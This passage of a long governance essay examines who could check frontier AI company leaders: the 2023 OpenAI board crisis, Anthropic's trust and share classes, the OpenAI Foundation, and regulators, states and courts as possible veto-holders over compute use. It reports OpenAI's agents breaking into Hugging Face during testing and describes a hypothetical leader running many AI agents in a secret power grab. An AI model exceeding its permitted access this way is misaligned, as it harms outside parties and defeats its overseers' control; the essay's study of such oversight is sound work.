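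Because the jurors decided the case on the time limit, they never considered whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains. They also did not decide the claim that Microsoft had helped, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman fight heads to appeal with core claims untested* predicted that he would.

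The claims in the case concerned Musk's donations and OpenAI's turn to profit. Nobody asked the jurors whether the board had good reason to dismiss Altman or whether his supporters were right to bring him back. OpenAI's victory in court is therefore not evidence that the directors were wrong, though the hostile testimony is not a finding in their favor either.

### Power or preparation?

The board may have lost because it had the legal power while other people controlled what OpenAI needed to operate. WilmerHale accepted that the directors could dismiss Altman, and no court ordered them to take him back, but they could not make the employees work for his successor. Toner's testimony about Microsoft's offer supports this explanation, as does Nadella's influence over the choice of directors even though Microsoft had no seat on the board. The timing also fits, since the directors were still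 determined in the early hours of Monday and gave way once it was clear that the staff would leave and had somewhere to go.

The role of compute is harder to establish. Microsoft does not seem to have threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing power. The direct threat was that staff would leave, and Microsoft's money and compute supported that threat. The compute mattered mainly because staff could plausibly use it to continue their work elsewhere.

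Others blame the directors, and plenty of evidence supports this too. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. The directors chose an interim chief executive who would not defend their decision, then another who threatened to quit over the lack of evidence. Nadella, who called the affair "amateur city", said he could not get clear answers from them. The board might have kept enough of the staff to survive if it had investigated first, published an explanation and found a committed successor.

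Better planning would have solved only part of such a board's problem. To win over Microsoft or the senior staff beforehand, the directors would have had to tell people who might tell Altman, and he needed only one of the four directors to change their vote. Sutskever used disappearing email with that risk in mind. The directors could safely have hired lawyers and drafted a fuller statement, but interviewing the people named in the memo would have been much riskier. A keyholder who suspects a chief executive of something worse would have the same problem.

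A better explanation probably would not have been enough either. Murati had supplied much of the evidence, and the directors had taken her through their reasons, yet she worked to bring Altman back. Sutskever had written the memo and still changed sides. Both said they feared the company would collapse, so a good explanation might have worked if it had come before the panic began. By Monday, many people were probably more concerned about whether OpenAI would exist in a week than about the allegations against Altman. Poor preparation seems to explain why opposition spread so fast, but the board gave way because the company could not function without the people who opposed it.

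A more favourable view is that the staff and investors corrected a bad decision. WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct did not require his removal supports this, as does the amount of unchecked hearsay in the memo. The directors came close to wrecking the company, and most of them were open to handing its leadership to a competitor. Murati had seen the problems first-hand and still thought Altman should stay. The company held together after his return.

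However, the employees signed without having seen the memo, and many presumably had money at stake. The directors who had seen it voted unanimously to dismiss Altman, and witnesses have since supported parts of it under oath. OpenAI's survival is weak evidence that the dismissal was wrong, because the staff had threatened to break up the company if Altman did not return.

Who was right matters less for the design of keys than it might seem, because even if the staff were right, the board could dismiss the chief executive only if the staff and the main investor would tolerate it. The same pressure would have protected a popular chief executive who deserved to be dismissed.

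### How a key differs from a dismissal

The directors were trying to remove a chief executive, which is harder than blocking a single training run. They needed someone to replace him and hundreds of people to follow that person. If the lock works, a board can keep the chips idle just by refusing to approve a run, and few engineers would resign over one blocked run. The episode may therefore make a board's key look weaker than it would be. But a chief executive who badly wanted the run could start the same kind of fight by threatening to leave with the staff, and the key would then work only if the board could withstand that threat.

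The complaints against Altman were about honesty and management, and nobody accused him of attempting a power grab. Both the staff and Microsoft could regard his return as good for the company. Many of them would presumably have reacted differently to credible evidence that he was planning to seize political power, but the directors would have had to present it within a couple of days to people who already distrusted them.

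Altman also had no controlling stake. A founder with Musk's or Zuckerberg's votes would not have needed 750 employees to threaten to leave. Altman still defeated a board that no shareholder could remove, so the case makes an ordinary chief executive look stronger than the law alone would suggest. But his employees' support helped him because the company needed its staff. If AI systems could have done most of their work, the threat to leave would have been much less effective, and the board might have held out if it controlled those systems.

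Microsoft's part in the episode suggests that giving keys to outsiders would not be enough. Altman could not dismiss Nadella, and OpenAI relied on Microsoft's computers, so Microsoft was about as independent of OpenAI's leadership as a supplier can be. It still ended up on Altman's side. Personal loyalty does not seem to have been the reason, since Microsoft had publicly backed Murati on the first day. It changed course when it expected the staff to leave with Altman. Nadella testified that Microsoft's responsibility was to its own shareholders, and that he wanted to protect its investment. A company with those interests would probably have refused a key to anyone whose plans endangered OpenAI's business, but would have had much less reason to refuse one to a chief executive whose plans kept the business running.

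## Trusts and foundations that appoint directors

In November 2023 Microsoft had an investment to protect, and the staff who backed Altman had jobs and shares. One response is to give a trust or foundation special voting rights to choose a company's directors. Its members own no shares in the company and do not work for it. Such a body is a *mission guardian* if its task is to protect a stated purpose against the company's owners or managers.

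Zuckerberg can replace any Meta director who refuses him because he has most of the votes. If a trust elected the directors instead, he could not remove any of them, even with the same shares. Two frontier AI companies have tried something like this, Anthropic through its Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI through a charitable foundation.

### Anthropic's design of 2023

When Anthropic described its trust in 2023, it argued that ordinary company law works badly for a business that could seriously harm people who never deal with it. Customers and suppliers can negotiate with a company, but the public cannot charge it for the risks it creates. Anthropic was already a *public benefit corporation*, a type of Delaware company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects alongside stockholders' financial interests. But only stockholders can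 elect, remove or sue those directors. Anthropic wanted people with no financial stake in the company to have some of that power.

Anthropic therefore created a class of stock, Class T, which only the trust holds and which lets it elect and remove some directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who drafted the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust would at first choose one of five directors, then two, and finally three. Each step depended on how much time had passed or how much money Anthropic had raised. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. It phased in this power because it wanted room to correct mistakes in an untried structure and thought a young company works better with fewer people to consult.

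Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. They included Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, and Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They must consult the chief executive and the directors about new trustees but do not need their consent. The chief executive can therefore influence who joins the trust but cannot appoint or dismiss trustees.

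The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need. The company may refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding a clearly disproportionate expense. It must also warn the trust before taking certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives two examples from the company's charter: transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares.

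The rules for changing the trust matter most for its independence. Morley and colleagues describe three routes:

- The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors can agree on one, but only until the trust gains the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders can make a change without the trustees.

Anthropic called the third route a "failsafe". It considered the trust an experiment that it was unlikely to get entirely right the first time. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power, because by then the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher.

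The trust agreement also lets the company, and groups of stockholders who have owned enough of it for long enough, sue to enforce the trust's terms. This protects investors against trustees who overreach, but it is less useful against trustees who do too little, because the public would suffer most from a power grab and does not have the same right.

### The trust's majority on the board

In April 2026, about a year before the deadline, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust made up a majority of its board. The board had grown to seven seats, and the trust had filled four. One of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and loops reports that his seat was still empty on 7 October.

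That left six directors on Anthropic's board. The trust had elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The other three were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; its president, his sister Daniela Amodei; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei could have decided a three-to-three split over a training run.

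He would presumably have had a conflict of interest in a vote on his own dismissal, but a tie would have left him in his job. The trust still had the power to restore its majority at any time by filling the seat, but a legal right to elect a majority gives no protection until the trust uses it.

Even with all four seats filled, the trust's directors can outvote the other three only if they all agree. OpenAI's board was in much the same position in 2023, when it needed four votes to dismiss Altman and had exactly four. Anthropic's trust has one advantage over that board, because it can replace a director who changes sides.

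### What the founders kept when Anthropic went public

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, set out a new division of votes for its sale of shares to the public. There are five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
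| E | Employees other than those co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the votes on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The company began trading on 19 November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that, as of that day, the trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders have 50.1 per cent of the general vote. This is the same basic arrangement as in the October plan, which the listing put into effect.

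The founders' voting power is unusually durable. A founder with ten votes per share gradually loses control as the company issues new stock or the founder sells, but the single Class F share always carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote, however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* also lists about 1.7 billion Class A shares for the founders, including some stock options, which is roughly 13 per cent of the company at the offer price. Together with the Class F share, these give the founders around 56 per cent of the general vote, and somewhat more once the non-voting Class N shares are excluded.

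Anthropic explains the arrangement by saying that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* adds that the arrangement insulates them from market pressure, and that they have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity. The argument is reasonable if the main danger is that investors will push the company to cut corners on safety. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make sure that AI systems were safe and under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Because investors cannot remove him, they will find it harder to make him either break that promise or keep it.

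### How much one founder can do alone

Dario Amodei has much less formal power than Musk has at SpaceX. Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, so four must agree to direct the Class F share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The other six are Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A chief executive who wanted to use the share in a power grab would need three of them to agree.

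Suppose each of the six founders would comply with probability 0.2, the same illustrative figure as for candidates to replace a keyholder. The chance that at least three comply is then about 10 per cent. A chief executive who could keep dismissing employees until three complied would succeed within twenty candidates about 79 per cent of the time. The founders are a better check, though no more honest than the employees in this example, because the chief executive has to persuade three of these six and cannot replace those who refuse.

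But if each founder would comply with probability 0.5, the chance rises to about 66 per cent. The founders also don't decide independently. They left OpenAI together, some have known one another for more than a decade, and two are siblings. They might all be right to trust a colleague whom outsiders suspect, or all be wrong.

The number of founders needed to direct the share will also fall as people leave, to three when five remain and two when three remain. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the final prospectus starts a 450-day countdown once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. Anthropic then takes back the Class F share without payment, so the founders' special vote could last about 18 months after the group shrinks to one or two. If founders must work at the company to remain eligible, whoever can dismiss a co-founder also has power over the 50.1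 per cent.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share generally follows the Class A holders' vote, so a divided group of founders would leave the decision to the other investors. Dario Amodei would still have some extra influence in that case because he also votes the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

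Once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This would slow a hostile buyer. The trust would keep the right to choose a majority of the directors, and Class A holders would elect the rest. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders leave. The company would then be much closer to the original idea, in which neither managers nor investors choose most of the board.

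### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic designed the failsafe for stockholders when no single group of them had a permanent majority. Critics worried that a few large investors might use it. Zach Stein-Perlman questioned the trust's power in the post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes how he later obtained the company's charter and its past versions from the State of Delaware. His doubt was understandable, because if stockholders can rewrite the trust without the trustees, it keeps its power only as long as too few of them want to rewrite it.

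The charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, shortly before going public, protects the trust more than this might suggest. It has no clause that lets stockholders override the trust, according to loops, and converting Class T shares into ordinary ones requires the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes. Any power to dissolve the trust without its consent would therefore have to come from the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. loops also found references to a voting agreement that might restrict whom the trust can appoint, and urged Anthropic to publish both documents.

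Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to override the trust. The employees' voting power would presumably come from their Class E shares, which let them vote only on limited matters. If he is right, the failsafe gives the company's own leaders and staff a way to overrule the trust, and its main effect is no longer to protect outside investors from the trustees.

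This makes the trust more secure against investors. If the Class F share counts in a vote to change the trust, the other stockholders together cannot reach even a simple majority without the founders. Google and Amazon each have a stake worth more than $100 billion, but Mowshowitz notes that they will receive Class N shares, which do not vote on general matters. An investor who thought the trust was costing the company money would have to persuade Anthropic's leaders to act.

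The trust is less secure against the people a key is meant to restrain. To overrule it, a chief executive would still need a majority of the founders and the support of enough staff, who might well refuse. Mowshowitz says the Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity, which may give more weight to people who care about the company's mission. But nearly all of OpenAI's staff took their chief executive's side within days in 2023. If Anthropic's trust dismissed a popular chief executive, the founders and employees would have the votes to overrule it and might be angry enough to do so.

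### From the trustees to the chips

The trust's influence over a training run passes through several groups of people:

| Who | Who chooses them | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees | The serving trustees, after consulting the chief executive and directors | The other trustees, when a one-year term ends |
| Four directors | The trust | The trust |
| Three directors | Stockholders, with the founders holding most of the votes | The same stockholders |
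| Chief executive | The board | The board |
| Other officers and staff | The chief executive and managers below | The chief executive and managers below |

The trustees are a considerable improvement on a safety officer or a board that answers to a controlling shareholder, because nobody below them in this chain can dismiss them. But they can dismiss the chief executive only through the directors they elect, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains.

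The trust also does not approve any use of compute. If the chief executive orders a large job that the trustees think is part of a power grab, they cannot refuse it. They can ask the four directors they elected to stop it, and replace any who will not. The new majority can then forbid the job or dismiss the chief executive. The job can run in the meantime, because nothing about the trust puts it on hold until the directors decide.

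The delay might decide the outcome. In an invented example, the job does irreversible harm after 30 days, and an employee warns the trustees on day 10. The company takes a week to answer their questions, the trustees need five days to decide and to replace two reluctant directors, and the new board meets three days later, on day 25, when it can still stop the job. If the warning had come on day 16, the board would have met on day 31, too late. Every step takes some time, and the chief executive's staff control the slowest one, answering questions. If the trustees held a key, delay would help them, because the job could not start until they were satisfied.

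The trust comes closest to holding a key under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires the trust's approval for some risk reports. The trust can refuse, but its approval covers a report about the company's models, not a particular job the models are given. A chief executive could also start a secret political operation with a model that had already passed. And the board can change the policy after consulting the trust, so the trust might have to replace directors to keep even this power.

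The duty to give notice is similarly narrow. It would give the trust advance warning if Anthropic's leaders tried to move a powerful model out of the company, but not if they used the model themselves without moving it. The trust can ask about such use, but it first has to suspect something.

The trust may still be doing what Anthropic wanted. In 2023 the company said it did not expect the trust to intervene in everyday decisions, and hoped it would give leaders a reason to take long-term risks seriously. A chief executive who knows that the trust can replace most of the board may well avoid conflict with it. This influence works best when the disagreement is about judgement, and is weaker against someone who expects a power grab to succeed before the board can meet.

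### Would the trustees use their power?

Mowshowitz doubts that the trust will focus on the dangers that justified creating it. He calls it a "good governance body" rather than an AI safety body. The directors it had in October support this reading, since they were best known for work in entertainment, medicine and government. They may be very good at noticing when a chief executive is misleading them, but they would probably need expert help to judge what a hundred thousand AI agents were doing.

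There is still a case for choosing them, because a power grab is a political act, and someone who has worked in a government or run a large company may recognise its early stages sooner than a machine learning researcher would. Narasimhan and Liddell sit on the board's safety and risk committee, which could hire technical advisers. But KSL reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei, one of the company's leaders, on its nominating and governance committee, which helps choose directors. The trust is meant to restrain leadership, but its power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which qualifies it for this exemption from one of the usual restraints.

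The trustees also face financial pressure, even though they own no shares. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. That is roughly thirteen times its annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A trustee who wanted to stop a valuable project for a year would hear that the company might not survive it, and OpenAI's directors heard a similar warning in 2023.

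That warning would be hard to believe now. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised about $79 billion more for itself in the public offering. Only about $70 billion of its commitments fall due within a year. It could probably afford a pause of several months, so the trustees are better placed to insist on one now than they may be when more of the commitments fall due.

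However, the listing has made a confrontation more visible. If the trust had replaced the chief executive while the company was private, employees could only have guessed at the effect on their wealth. Now they could watch the share price fall within minutes. Most existing holders cannot sell all their shares for up to 180 days, but employees could sell up to a tenth of theirs from the first day. A sharp fall might turn the staff against the trust before the trustees had explained their decision, and on Mowshowitz's reading, those employees would have a part in overruling the trust.

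### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit has more power over the company's board than Anthropic's trust has over Anthropic's, but it is less independent of the board it oversees. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI Group, whereas Anthropic's trust chooses only four of seven. On paper, OpenAI's chief executive and investors have no say over who sits on the board.

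In practice, the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group had almost the same members at the time of the restructuring. Sam Altman and every other Foundation director except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, also sat on the Group's board. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware call for some further separation.

The overlap matters because a guardian is useful mainly when the board has failed. If most of OpenAI Group's directors approved a dangerous project, the Foundation would have to replace them, but the people deciding whether to do so would be nearly the same people who had approved it. They might reconsider, since they have a duty to the Foundation's charitable mission, but they would have no new information and some reason to defend their earlier decision. Anthropic's trustees would at least be reviewing a decision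 they had not made.

The Foundation also started with about 26 per cent of OpenAI Group's shares, which gives it a great deal of money for charitable work if the company does well. Stopping a profitable project would therefore reduce the Foundation's own funds. Anthropic's trust has no comparable stake and would lose no money by doing the same. The Foundation's directors owe a legal duty to the mission and could still decide that it required stopping the project. But the shareholding brings back some of the financial interest that a mission guardian is supposed to avoid.

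The Foundation comes closer to having a key. Its safety and security committee, which Kolter chaired, can require OpenAI to halt the release of a model without first replacing the board. But this power covers only releases, and a leader planning a power grab might prefer to keep the best model unreleased. Extending the power to large internal jobs would address that, though the committee would still depend on a Foundation board that shares nearly all its members with the company.

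Altman could not dismiss the Foundation's directors on his own, because the Foundation chooses its own board, as the old nonprofit did. The events of 2023 showed that such directors can legally remove a chief executive but may quickly have to give way, and the new structure largely leaves that problem in place.

### Ben & Jerry's and the danger of being overthrown

Critics like Stein-Perlman fear that mission guardians are too weak. Fried and Reiter warned in 2026 that guardians may harm investors, and that people who lose from the guardians' decisions may overthrow them. They cite the American ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which had an independent board for 25 years before its owner forced out some of the members.

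Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. The founders of Ben & Jerry's cared about its political and social campaigns, so the merger agreement created an independent board to protect its social mission and the integrity of the brand. The board could choose most of its own members. Unilever kept control of Ben & Jerry's finances and operations, and could appoint its chief executive after consulting the board.

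In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied Palestinian territory. In June 2022 its owner, Unilever, sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, who could carry on selling there. The independent board sued, but a federal judge refused to freeze the deal that August, and the two sides settled in December. Unilever got around a decision the board believed it had the authority to make, without removing any board members.

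In November 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever again, accusing it of silencing the brand's statements about the war in Gaza. In 2025 it alleged that Unilever had removed its chief executive over the brand's activism. Unilever then moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. In December 2025 Magnum announced new rules for Ben & Jerry's independent board, including a nine-year limit on membership. Three long-serving members had to leave, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal.

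Magnum presented these changes as good governance, and many boards have term limits for sensible reasons. But the changes also show how an owner can remove a guardian without claiming a power to dismiss anyone. An owner that can change the eligibility rules can wait for them to exclude the people it dislikes. A company that wanted friendlier trustees could do the same if it had the votes to amend the trust.

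Anthropic's trust is in a stronger position than the Ben & Jerry's board was. That board protected one subsidiary and depended on a contract with an owner that held all the shares. The trust elects most of the directors of the whole company, and they could refuse to sell a business or dismiss the executive who proposed the sale. The trust's rights are also part of the company's charter, and investors knew about the trust before they bought. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had suggested eight days earlier, so the possibility that the trust would one day cost them money did not put buyers off, though they may have thought it would never happen.

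The complaints that guardians are too strong and that they are too weak can both be true of the same guardian at different times. A trust that never acts against the owners' interests can look secure for years, because they have no reason to attack it. Ben & Jerry's campaigned on many subjects under Unilever without losing its board. A guardian's security is really tested when it blocks something that the owners or managers badly want, and a power grab would be an extreme case of that.

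Fried and Reiter warn that investors have the strongest reason to overthrow a guardian, but at Anthropic investors could hardly do it without the founders. The founders and employees are the greater danger to the trust. Anthropic could reduce that danger by barring both groups from voting on changes to the trust that lack the trustees' consent. The power to make such changes, which is meant as a failsafe, would then belong to outside investors again, and they would have the same financial motive to use it that Unilever had.

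## Which outsiders could hold a key

Anthropic's trust is fairly secure against outside investors, but less so against the founders and employees who work with the chief executive every day. An *external holder*, meaning a keyholder whom leadership cannot appoint, remove or bypass, would avoid this problem. Many outsiders already question AI companies, inspect them or take them to court. But as of November 2026, none was publicly known to have a standing right to approve or refuse a frontier company's use of its own compute before a job started, though Florida had asked a court to create something close to such a right.

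### Five tests

A reliable external holder would need to pass five tests:

1. Leadership did not appoint it.
2. Leadership cannot remove it or stop its pay.
3. It can see what it is approving.
4. If it refuses, the job does not run.
5. It does not stand to gain from the power grab.

The last test matters because independence alone does not make someone refuse. A regulator with a secure job and a binding veto might still approve a plot if the plotters had promised her a place in the new government.

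Most existing arrangements fail because the outsider's refusal does not bind the company. The word "oversight" can obscure this because people use it for several different powers. An evaluator with *access* can look inside the company, an official who receives *reports* learns what it has done or plans to do, and a court that imposes *penalties* can punish it afterwards. An outsider with all of these powers might still be unable to stop a dangerous job before it runs, because that requires a key.

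| Candidate | Independent of leadership? | Sees the job? | Can refuse it in advance? | Could gain from a power grab? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Partly, since the customer can leave | Sees the load, rarely the purpose | Only on chips they rent out | Yes, as investors and suppliers |
| US federal regulators | Yes, but many answer to the president | Little | No | Yes, if the president is involved |
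| State attorneys general | Yes | Some, often late | No, but they can ask a court | Less likely |
| Courts | Yes | What the parties show them | Yes, once someone sues | Less likely |
| Embedded evaluators | No, under a simple contract | More than other outsiders | No | Less likely, unless they want future work |
| Rival developers | Mostly, apart from shared investments | No | No | Yes, if offered a share |
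| European Commission | Yes | On request | Can restrict sales in the EU | Less likely |
| Civil-society trustees | Depends on who chooses them | Depends on the rules | No | Less likely |

### Cloud companies

A cloud company has the most direct power over compute because it controls the machines. If it refuses to supply them, an AI company cannot run its job there, even if that company's chief executive wants to. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that cloud providers, investors, insurers and customers should deal only with AI companies that accept outside supervision. They expect this to constrain companies that are willing to cooperate, but not others.

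Cloud providers lose this power when an AI company owns its data centres. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all run large ones, and they are also the companies whose founders have extra votes. A rule that relied on cloud providers would therefore be least effective at the companies with the weakest boards.

A provider also has only a limited view of what its customers are doing. It can measure how many chips a job uses and for how long, but customers expect it not to look at their data. It might struggle to tell a hundred thousand agents planning a political operation from the same number writing software. And suspending a customer's whole account over one suspicious job could cut off everyone who uses that company's ordinary products.

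The cloud provider's finances may be the biggest problem. Fortune (2025) reported that under OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, Microsoft received about 27 per cent of the business and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI's leaders cannot dismiss Microsoft's executives, but they can take future orders elsewhere. Microsoft put its investment first in 2023, and it now has more to lose. Google and Amazon are in a similar position with Anthropic because they both supply it and own shares in it.

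### Federal regulators in the United States

A federal regulator would be in a much better position than a cloud provider. Taxpayers would fund it, and Congress could require companies to disclose their largest jobs and wait for approval. No federal agency has that role today.

Congress has mostly asked questions so far. The Associated Press's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to judge its models. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The pause would stop work in advance, but across the whole industry. Whether anyone could refuse a particular job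 after the pause would depend on the regulator's rules.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord, which CBS News describes as a "statement of principles" in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The companies promised "robust internal controls". According to the Associated Press report on the signing, the accord also covers an external auditor and a board committee.

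A voluntary accord gives nobody outside the companies a key. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg both signed, and each has enough votes to choose the directors who would supervise the controls he promised. The external auditor might discover that a company had broken its promise, but that would not be illegal. The accord may still help against ordinary carelessness, particularly if companies publish what their auditors find.

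Davidson and colleagues see contracts as a quicker route than legislation. Governments buy a great deal of AI, so they could demand a veto over especially dangerous projects or deployments as a condition of purchase. Davidson and colleagues point out that the contract would also restrain the government, which cannot change the supplier's terms of service by itself. But a company that valued a project more than government business could give up the contract.

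Even a regulator with a binding veto could come to depend on the company it regulates. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX. The regulator let Boeing check its own aircraft before two crashes killed 346 people. An AI regulator would be tempted to do the same, because the company would have more engineers and understand its models better. The president can also replace many of the officials who run federal agencies, which would seriously weaken this check if the president supported the power grab.

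### State attorneys general

The attorneys general of Delaware and California have unusual powers over OpenAI because its parent is a charity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware charities. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

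Both offices obtained commitments from OpenAI in October 2025 before they let its restructuring go ahead. The agreement signed by the California Department of Justice (2025) requires OpenAI's nonprofit to give 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four things:

- a change of control of the business;
- a change to the mission in the business's charter;
- a loss of the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors, or a material cut in its other share rights;
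- a move of either headquarters out of California.

Senior managers must also be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter. The office can hire experts to review the transactions on the list and charge the nonprofit for their work. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, and any dispute goes to a San Francisco court whose jurisdiction OpenAI has accepted. OpenAI's leadership therefore cannot dismiss this overseer or easily stop paying for its reviews.

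But the list does not include any use of compute. If the chief executive assigned a hundred thousand agents to a secret political operation, OpenAI would not have to notify the attorney general first. The office might ask about such work at a quarterly meeting, but it would need a reason to suspect it. The Delaware commitments have the same gap, since they give Jennings advance notice only of significant changes in corporate governance.

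California's SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries could alert officials to a dangerous system that the public has never seen. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law does not make a company wait for approval.

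#### What the states did after the Hugging Face attack

California and Delaware used these powers after the July attack, which OpenAI announced on 21 July. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and had served a subpoena by early October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Delaware also served an investigative subpoena, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

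Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, 118 days after its announcement. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, and that it has investigated the incident openly.

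An attorney general who learned of a power grab in progress would presumably move faster. In the CBS dispute, directors got a hearing two days after they sued. But Bonta also says OpenAI failed to provide detailed information about dozens of other incidents (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). If he is right, even an office with subpoena powers and regular meetings struggled to find out what the company's systems had done, and a chief executive hiding a plot would probably reveal less.

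Fifteen attorneys general from other states demanded in a letter that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it could show the testing was safe. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* also lists demands to preserve documents and protect employees who report wrongdoing. The letter itself was not binding.

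#### Florida's request for outside approval

Florida went further on 28 September, when it asked a state judge for a temporary order barring OpenAI from developing any AI model without "independent third-party guardrails and approval" (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). Whoever gave that approval could also refuse it, and so would hold something very close to a key.

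The proposed key covers only the development of new models, so a leader could still use existing ones for a power grab. It might also apply only in Florida. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* notes that the law behind the request allows orders that are "effective throughout the state", while OpenAI's headquarters are in California. OpenAI could also pick a friendly third party if it were allowed to choose.

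The judge had not yet ruled on Florida's motion when FOX 13 reported it in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. OpenAI ended its September training pause on 1 October, three days after Florida filed the motion. This is fairly good evidence that nobody outside OpenAI had the power to approve its training.

#### Pressure on the states

A company can find it hard to influence an attorney general directly, but the state may depend on the company's success. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026. Half of it was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California's agreement with OpenAI mentions the company's jobs and tax revenue. Attorney General Bonta sued anyway, which suggests that the state's financial interest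 has not captured his office. However, a lawsuit over past conduct threatens much less revenue than a long halt to training would.

The federal government could also weaken a state's key. CBS News reports that Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, and the California Department of Justice says it has opposed three federal attempts to prevent state regulation. A chief executive with allies in Congress or the White House might be able to get a state's key abolished without any influence over the state.

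### Courts

Courts can already issue binding orders, and judges do not depend on an AI company for their jobs or salaries. An injunction can forbid an action before it happens. But a court has to wait for someone to bring a case, and it knows mainly what the parties tell it.

Disputes over which court should hear a case can also delay it. Florida first sued OpenAI in June, and OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court. Tom's Hardware reports that Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back to state court. The California agreement reduces this risk by naming the court in advance, but only for disputes about the agreement itself.

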